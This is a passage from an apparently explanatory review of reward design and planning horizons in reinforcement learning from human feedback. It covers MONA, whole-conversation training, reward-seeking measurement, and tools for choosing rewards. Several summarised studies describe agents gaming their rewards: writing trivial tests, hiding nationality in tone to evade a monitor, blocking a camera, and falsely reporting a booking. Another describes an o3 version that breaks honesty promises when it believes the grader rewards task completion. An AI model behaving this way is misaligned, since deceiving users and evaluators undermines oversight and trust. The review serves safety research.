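Most of this behaviour would be rewarded even at γ = 0, so these results are not strong evidence for short horizons. A false report of a successful booking, for example, pleases the user immediately. The advice about harmful actions most clearly needs a longer horizon, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated later replies more highly, but Williams and colleagues themselves call that setup unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase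 in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. Their study therefore shows that a model can learn to manipulate its evaluator within one or two turns, but not how much worse a long horizon would make the manipulation.

In principle, a model trained to maximize ratings over a longer horizon can gain from a step that earns nothing now but makes high ratings easier to get later.

### Moving foresight from the agent to the evaluator

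Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the reason to prepare without giving up on long tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula has no term for the rewards that actually follow, so γ is 0. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan if the evaluator understands the purpose of each step.

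For example, suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward for passing those tests. Thorough tests earn 0.9 for quality, but the best code the agent can then write earns only 0.6. Trivial tests earn 0.8, and the code that follows earns 1. An ordinary, far-sighted agent compares totals of 1.5 and 1.8 and writes trivial tests. A MONA agent compares 0.9 with 0.8, writes thorough tests, and then writes the best code it can.

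Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by making its current action look better to the evaluator than it is, but not by arranging for better ratings later.

MONA was tested in three tasks designed to encourage reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer would not want. In each task, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

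The coding task worked like the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests and then a solution, and another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and earned high rewards, but its solutions did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower rewards but better solutions. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, which they acknowledge may have affected what it learned.

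In the second task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not, and its score was about the best possible without nationality.

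In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the ordinary agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third task was a small grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box earned a reward of 1 and each step subtracted 0.01, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in, provided this took fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve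 the task. Even with large errors, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to solve the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. The approval in this task came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which a designer would not usually have.

### Foresight, hindsight and the cost to capability

MONA's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. To show why, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval in the loan task with a simulated outcome. They gave the agent's rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's loan decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this signal affected the frozen copy's decisions.

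This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who improved their chatbots by showing raters simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this hindsight method and argue that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to rely on foresight and deal with misleading single replies in other ways.

The two experiments differ in which part of the evaluation was unreliable. In the shopping task, the outcome was a good measure of what the shopper wanted, but her prediction was poor because the chatbot had misled her. In the loan task, the outcome was a bad measure because it rewarded discrimination, while judging the rewritten text did no harm. A designer who can measure outcomes well but doubts the raters' predictions has reason to use hindsight, and one who trusts the predictions but cannot measure outcomes well has reason to use MONA. In a long and unfamiliar task,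 both the predictions and the outcome measure may be unreliable.

MONA also cannot prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. A flattering reply is a single step too, so MONA would not have fixed the GPT-4o update or the false claims in the shopping task. If raters think about the rest of the conversation, standard RLHF is already close to MONA with one reply as the step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the evaluator can judge accurately.

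An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies that its evaluator does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, so an evaluator judging it in advance would probably not have approved it. In the loan task, by contrast, the reward lost under MONA came from using nationality, so losing it was an improvement. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer check. They do not recommend it for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough.

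### Scoring whole conversations

One argument for training on whole conversations concerns vague requests. If a user asks for help with an article without saying who will read it, a model that asks about the readers may eventually write a better one. But a rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete draft. Lang and colleagues argue that the rater cannot know which reply is better without seeing how the user responds and what the model does with the answer.

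They therefore have an evaluator compare two finished conversations. Their method looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π is preferred to π′)

Here P is the probability that the evaluator prefers a conversation produced by π to one produced by π′. To train individual replies, the method estimates how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred after each possible reply. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Standard RLHF is the special case where the conversation has one turn.

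Lang and colleagues tested this with a small language model that played a teacher explaining a topic to a student. A larger model judged the lessons against written principles of good teaching. Methods that learned from whole conversations did significantly better than those that learned from single turns. In a second task, the model played a car dealer trying to get a high price, and learning from comparisons worked about as well as learning from the price itself.

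The car dealer example also shows why longer horizons cause concern. Lang and colleagues point out that asking too high a price can look like a mistake in one turn but be part of a good sales strategy over the whole conversation. An objective that covers the whole conversation can reward a dealer for manipulating a buyer as well as a teacher for guiding a student.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep a separate score for each reply but base it on what the reply leads to. For each candidate reply, a program simulates several more turns with a language model playing the user, and then scores the whole conversation. The score is

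task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average score over the simulated continuations.

The program scores the conversation as a whole, which avoids the problem of the chatbot that gets more reward by spreading its help over six replies. An extra turn adds no reward by itself, and it increases the text penalty until the penalty reaches its limit.

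The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions. The table shows the results, in percentages, for one of the four trained versions.

| Task | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | Trained on simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
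| Writing code (tests passed) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Solving mathematics problems (accuracy) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model. In absolute terms, the table shows gains of 2 to 4 percentage points. Interactivity rose much more, by 46.3%, but interactivity was also part of the training reward.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one does not isolate the effect of the horizon, so the researchers also trained versions for document editing on immediate rewards alone. One of these used the same kinds of reward but simulated no future turns. The versions that simulated one to three future turns did better on similarity to the target text, length and interactivity. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by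 10.4%.

The study with people matters because training could exploit faults in both the simulated user and the model acting as judge. But people's satisfaction at the end of a session can also mislead, as the shopping experiment showed. Scoring a reply by its simulated consequences is also the kind of approval that brought reward hacking back in the loan task. Looking ahead did improve results in these tasks, but the conversations were short and the designers had a reasonable measure of success.

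### Varying the discount factor directly

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained models with different values of γ and compared them with exact solutions. The agent has to identify a hidden target. At each step it can either use a tool that gives a noisy clue, for a penalty, or answer and end the episode. The task is small enough for a program to calculate the best policy.

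The researchers trained small Transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, with rewards for progress towards an answer. The discount factor, γ, determined how much credit an action received for later progress. At γ = 0, the reward favours a policy that considers only the value of the next clue. At γ = 1, it favours the policy with the best final outcome, because the rewards for progress add up to that outcome plus a constant.

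The trained models' behaviour changed along with the objective. On test cases where the two policies disagree, the models mostly matched the short-sighted policy at γ = 0.5 and the best policy at γ = 0.7. Between γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the objective stopped favouring any wrong action in these cases, and raising γ further made almost no difference to the models' behaviour.

The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on written descriptions of the task. It behaved more like the best planner when its reward depended on the outcome, and more like the short-sighted policy when it was rewarded for immediate progress. This difference remained when they reworded the descriptions. They did not repeat the gradual change in γ with this model.

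Raising γ had the opposite effect in Knox and Stone's episodic grid, where people's praise let the agent collect more reward by looping than by finishing. In the language-model case, the designers built a reward whose total agreed with the outcome, so giving more weight to later reward brought the agent closer to the goal. Raising γ makes an agent's behavior depend more on total reward, which helps only when that total matches what the designer wants.

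### From one reward model to many graders

The reward in current training comes from different sources than in the 2022 recipe. In May 2025, OpenAI described its method for ChatGPT as fine-tuning on good replies, followed by reinforcement learning with many reward signals. These cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written guidelines, and whether users like the replies. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, so designers now choose the weights as well as the horizon when they set the objective. The GPT-4o update shows that adding a signal can upset the balance between the existing ones.

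Developers also use much more reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, in which an automatic grader checks the result. A model that searches the web or runs code receives new information between outputs, so a single user request can involve many steps. A reward for the final result then covers all of these steps, so the horizon for such tasks is already much longer than one reply to one prompt.

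Training on people's preferences has changed less. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, a 2026 position paper by Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, argues that most methods still optimise separate outputs and treat preferences as fixed. It proposes rewarding the whole interaction, including what the person does. For example, a programmer may like receiving finished code but come to rely on it too much. A model that admits uncertainty may be less popular at first but lead to better work. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test this objective.

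With more training against graders, a model may learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing the intended task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

To separate the influence of the grader's preferences from that of the developers', the researchers train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents about what its grader and developers prefer. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other the preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently, with each leaning towards what its documents say the grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it thinks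 the grader wants. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could complete its work only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

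| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only when it held that belief would have concluded that training had improved it.

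In 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during the run, though more strongly in some than in others. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to any belief the documents taught them. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

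These experiments show that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to, as well as how capable it is. They do not show which part of the objective caused the change, because there was no matching o3 run with a shorter horizon or a different grader. A shorter horizon would probably not solve the problem completely. Under MONA, training would give a reward-seeking model no incentive to set up later rewards, but the model could still choose each step to win the evaluator's approval.

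## How to search for an objective that fits human teaching

Knox and Stone divide teaching by reward into two steps: the designer defines a learning objective, and the agent improves on it with experience. Their experiments add an outer loop, in which the designer tries several objectives and keeps the one that leads to the best behaviour:

1. List candidate objectives, such as several discount factors for an episodic and a continuing version of the task.
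2. Have real people teach an agent under each candidate.
3. Let each agent optimise its objective as well as it can.
4. Score the resulting behaviour by a measure of the task that no agent optimised, such as the number of trips to the goal.

The last step requires a known task. Trainers normally decide for themselves what to teach, but Knox and Stone assigned the task so that they could score the results.

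### A search in the corridor

The table applies this procedure to three trainers in the corridor. All three give the robot 1 for a step towards them. For a step away, one gives 0 (p = 0), one gives −0.5 and one gives −1. "Arrives" means the best policy for the objective brings the robot to its trainer.

| Learning objective | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |
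| Episodic, γ = 0.7 | Paces | Arrives | Arrives |
| Episodic, γ = 0.9 | Paces | Paces | Arrives |
| Episodic, γ = 0.99 | Paces | Paces | Arrives |
| Continuing, γ = 0.99 | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives |

The myopic and continuing objectives work for all three trainers. A designer who tested only the trainer with p = 1 would see no difference between the five objectives.

The myopic and continuing objectives no longer tie when trainers are more varied. If a trainer rewards only the robot's arrival, a myopic robot learns nothing about the rest of the corridor, while a far-sighted robot in a continuing task walks straight to the trainer. If a trainer gives a reward of 3 for coming through a doorway halfway along, the myopic robot arrives but the far-sighted one stays at the doorway. If 10% of people reward only arrival and 5% reward a doorway in this way, the myopic objective fails for 10% of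 people and the continuing one for 5%. Swapping the percentages reverses the ranking. The best choice therefore depends on how common each habit is, which a designer can learn only from real people.

The table also treats each trainer's habits as fixed, but live trainers adapt to the agent they are training, so the designer needs new sessions for every candidate objective. An experimenter needs roughly 80 trainers per objective to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60% at the usual 5% threshold. Knox and Stone had about 20 in each group of their largest comparison. Stored feedback can narrow the list of candidates first, but feedback given to a myopic agent is biased against far-sighted objectives, so a candidate that fails on it may still deserve a live test.

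The list of candidates could also be longer than the one Knox and Stone used. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a goal can be expressed as maximising reward exactly when the preferences behind it meet five conditions. Four are standard axioms of rational choice, such as having no circular preferences. The fifth is that when the same step is added before two possible futures, the preference between them must not reverse and must shrink by a factor that depends only on that step. This discount factor can differ from one step to another.

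An episodic task then gives the step into the goal a discount factor of 0, and a continuing task gives it the same discount factor as the other steps. A designer can choose any value in between. In the corridor, with γ = 0.99 for ordinary steps and a trainer who never punishes, the robot walks to her if the discount factor for the step into the goal is above about 0.94 and paces if it is below. Knox and Stone tested only the two ends of this range.

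### Giving a limited agent a different goal

Researchers who study programmed rewards have a formal version of this search, called the optimal reward problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from evolution. An animal's fitness depends on its offspring, but it feels rewards for eating, drinking and exploring. They ask which rewards would lead a learning agent to the highest fitness. Given an agent A, a set of possible reward functions and a range of environments, the best reward function is

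r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the whole history of agent A learning with reward r in one of the environments, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. One optimisation sits inside another. In the inner one, the agent learns to maximise r. In the outer one, the designer searches for the r whose learner scores best on F.

Their main example is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and eating satisfies it for one step. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving one value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one penalised thirst slightly, by 0.04 per step while the agent was hungry, although drinking adds nothing to fitness. Every reward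 function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst but ate too little.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such differences help because practical agents are limited. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors and stays there. The bird sees a worm only when the two are on the same square, and it does not remember which corridors it has just checked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

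Sorg and colleagues compared the designer's own reward function (1 for each worm) with the best one they could find in a family that also rewards the bird for doing things it has not done recently. The table shows their averages converted into worms eaten in 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Limited agent, designer's own reward | 2 |
| Limited agent, best reward found | 14,900 |
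| Agent that keeps track of where worms could be | 23,060 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it kept returning to where it had last eaten. Each failed visit lowered its estimate of the chance of finding a worm there, but the estimate never reached zero, and its model gave no value to corridors it had not explored. The best reward function put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, which led the bird to visit all three corridors.

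Whether the extra reward helps depends on how limited the agent is. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, or to one that could plan the eight steps needed to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a goal different from its designer's.

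That conjecture is not reassuring for human teaching, because the designer has no reward function for the task, only the trainer's signals, and a stronger agent exploits any gap between those signals and the task more fully. A designer may therefore have two separate reasons to adjust the objective: the agent is limited, and the trainer's rewards do not add up to what the trainer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) studies a related case in which the designer may have made mistakes in writing the reward function, so the agent treats that function as evidence about the true goal.

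Human teaching also makes the outer search much slower. Singh and colleagues could try every reward function on their list because each trial was a simulation. With 20 trainers per candidate and five minutes per session, a list of 3,240 candidates would take 5,400 hours of teaching. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) sought a faster search by adjusting the reward step by step from experience during the agent's lifetime. With a human trainer, the agent's objective would shift while the trainer was still learning how to teach it.

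### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

When people search for a reward function by hand, the result may suit only the algorithm they used. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call this overfitting. A reward function is overfit if it performs better than some alternative with the algorithms and settings the designer tried, but worse than that alternative across the wider range that matters. In their survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

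They returned to the task with food and water and ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the functions by how long the agent avoided hunger, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared rankings between four different algorithms, using a smaller set of 107 reward functions, and the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of the reward functions, the agent averaged a total of 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 steps under another.

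The objective that works best with one learning algorithm may not work best with another. A fair test would therefore run the best few candidates with at least one other algorithm and with new trainers, since a designer who compares many objectives using the same algorithm and the same people can overfit to both.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Sixteen of them (53%) chose a final reward function that described the task incorrectly, because its best policy failed for at least some positions of the food and water. Another count covered the 22 people who had tried more than one reward function and whose functions worked in the easier positions. Of these, 15 had overfit, meaning that at least one function they rejected did clearly better than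 their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, which is a fairly easy test to meet.

These experts made the same mistake as ordinary trainers. Most of them (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, without working out what the rewards would add up to. One expert, who knew that the agent would add up its rewards, gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for the other two combinations. The best policy under these rewards is a positive circuit in which the agent stays at the water and drinks forever, collecting 0.3 per step, even though the order of the rewards looks sensible.

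Booth and colleagues could detect these failures because their task has an obvious score. They note that such a measure is hard to specify for many tasks, and that their method would not apply to them. A designer without such a measure can ask trainers to judge the finished behaviour, but that brings back the weaknesses of human evaluation. For example, shoppers gave high ratings to a chatbot that had misled them.

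### Simulated trainers and ambiguous feedback

Simulated trainers are cheaper than people, but how they are programmed can determine the result. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, for example, reward-maximising agents looked adequate when the teacher rewarded only arrival at the goal, and poor when it rewarded each correct step. Whoever programs the trainer has to choose one of these habits, although the experiment is meant to show which one people have.

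Making the simulation more realistic may not be enough. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained robots with simulated people in two settings, driving on a motorway and handing over an object. They measured how closely each simulation resembled recorded human behaviour and how well robots performed after training with it. The usual measures of realism did not consistently predict the robots' performance. Even when the researchers knew the exact mix of behaviour the robots would meet in the test, training on a different mix sometimes worked better.

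The simulated people in that study were drivers and partners, not trainers, and the finding concerns practice, where a robot can learn something useful from an unusual partner. A designer comparing objectives uses simulated trainers for testing, so the objectives must rank in the same order as they would with real trainers. The most direct check is to run two or three objectives with both real and simulated trainers and compare the rankings.

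Different reward functions can fit the same human feedback equally well. Sowerby and colleagues propose a way to choose among reward functions that have the same best policy. For each function, they find a threshold, the smallest discount factor from which every value up to the agent's own still gives the intended policy. Agents usually learn faster from functions with a low threshold. In a grid with a goal and a patch of lava, a program that searched for such functions raised the number of correct choices in 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364. However, learning was fastest at an intermediate threshold rather than the lowest, and the designer must already know the right policy to use the method.

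### Measuring whether a reward agrees with a person

Training an agent for every candidate takes time. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced, allows a check before any training. A person ranks some recorded behaviours, or just compares some pairs of them. A program then computes the return of each behaviour under a reward function and a discount factor, and counts how often the returns agree with the person:

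coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's judgement and in the returns, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Calculating it does not require a correct reward function for comparison. If the behaviours start from the same situations and the task never ends, adding potential-based rewards does not change the coefficient.

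The coefficient can compare learning objectives as well as rewards because its calculation includes the discount factor. The table gives the returns of four behaviours in the episodic corridor at γ = 0.7, for a robot that starts five steps away and a trainer who never punishes.

| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Walks straight to her | 2.77 |
| Steps forward and back once, then walks to her | 2.36 |
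| Paces forever at the far end | 1.96 |
| Walks up to her, then paces forever | 2.86 |

She prefers the direct walk to the detour, and either of them to pacing. If she judges only these three behaviours, the objective ranks all three pairs as she does and the coefficient is 1, although a robot with this objective will never reach her. The fourth behaviour adds two pairs, both in the wrong order, and the coefficient falls to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Because the score depends on which behaviours are compared, Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied ones, taken from agents partly trained on different reward functions. An agent trained on the candidate objective is an especially good source, because it will tend to find the behaviour that objective overrates.

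In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions for the food and water task. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw the coefficient with a chart. The test favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking behind it came from the same task measure used to judge the participants' choices.

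*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder study, in which 11 other practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers had compared pairs of landing clips. All participants could see how their weights scored the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The groups were very small, and the published mean and standard error for the group of five imply that one person's rewards worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did.

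The participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit a reward model by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. The standard loss for comparisons grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the option the person rejected, so a few mistaken choices can change the model a lot. The loss based on the coefficient has an upper limit. In three simulated tasks, reward models trained with it did as well as or better than those trained with the standard loss.

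### Recovering what the agent was taught

A language model's reward usually comes from a reward model or another language model, and developers may not know everything it encourages. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a program, Obj-Disco, that tries to put such a reward into words. Obj-Disco uses copies of the model saved at different points in training. It finds the prompts where its current description explains the reward worst, and shows another language model how the replies to those prompts changed during training. That model proposes objectives such as "more concise". Obj-Disco keeps the one that best explains the remaining reward, as long as other models can score it consistently and it follows a regular trend. It then repeats the process.

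For popular open reward models, the resulting lists explained more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In a case study on safety training, the program found that the reward also made the model more willing to discuss illegal acts, an effect other methods rarely detected.

A designer could use this method to check whether a candidate objective encourages something nobody intended. But it would not reveal a problem with the horizon, because each objective on the list scores a single reply to a single prompt. The list might never include a reward for keeping a conversation going over many turns.

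Sometimes the quickest way to find out what a trainer meant is to ask her. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so analyzing them can't show which is true.

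The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns the reward, it gives each set of demonstrations more weight for the features the person was attending to. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, asking these questions led to more accurate rewards than asking random ones or simply collecting more demonstrations.

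The same approach could help with evaluations. When a trainer praises every step that stays in the corridor, in either direction, the robot can't learn from that praise where to go, whatever the discount factor. An agent that noticed equal praise for opposite moves could ask whether the direction matters.

### Changing the teaching to suit the objective

All of these tools take the trainer's way of judging as given. In their 2025 work on preference models, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did the opposite by choosing a model of how people compare clips and trying to make people's choices fit it better. They tested three methods, each in its own study: showing people the quantities that their choices depend on in the model, teaching them to judge by those quantities, and rewording the question. They aimed to change how people turn what they want into a choice, without changing what they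 want. All three methods had significant effects.

Some of these methods are more practical than others. To show people the partial return or the regret of a clip, the experimenter must already know the correct reward function, in which case there is no need to learn it. Teaching people takes time, but they can practise on a task with known rewards before they judge a real one. Changing the question people are asked takes almost no effort.

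Knox and Stone preferred to fit the objective to the way people already teach, so they gave trainers little instruction. They told trainers that pressing a key more often made the feedback stronger and that small delays did not matter. They did not tell them what number each press stood for, because ordinary users would not know it. Their results therefore show how objectives perform with nearly untaught trainers, but not how much a short lesson would help.

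In the corridor, trainers would need to learn only one simple rule. If they all took off as much for a step away as they gave for a step forward, all five objectives in the first table would work. That rule fails in Ho and colleagues' dog-training task, where trainers would need to follow a much harder one and make sure that the rewards around any loop never add up to more than zero. Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study still rated one situation at a time, which suggests that knowing how an agent uses reward is not enough. The moon-lander study is more encouraging, because participants did better once the program showed them how well their rewards matched the expert's choices.

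The choice of objective depends heavily on who the trainers are. A company that pays people to compare replies can train them for hours and test them before it uses their judgements. It cannot do that with the millions of users who press a thumbs-up button, so the objective has to fit the way those users already respond.

A designer can combine the two strategies by varying the instructions and the interface in the search, along with the discount factor and the treatment of endings. For example, a designer could test the episodic and continuing objectives at γ = 0.99, each with and without a short lesson on punishing retreats. If the lesson helps only with the episodic objective, the designer can use the continuing objective and skip the lesson.
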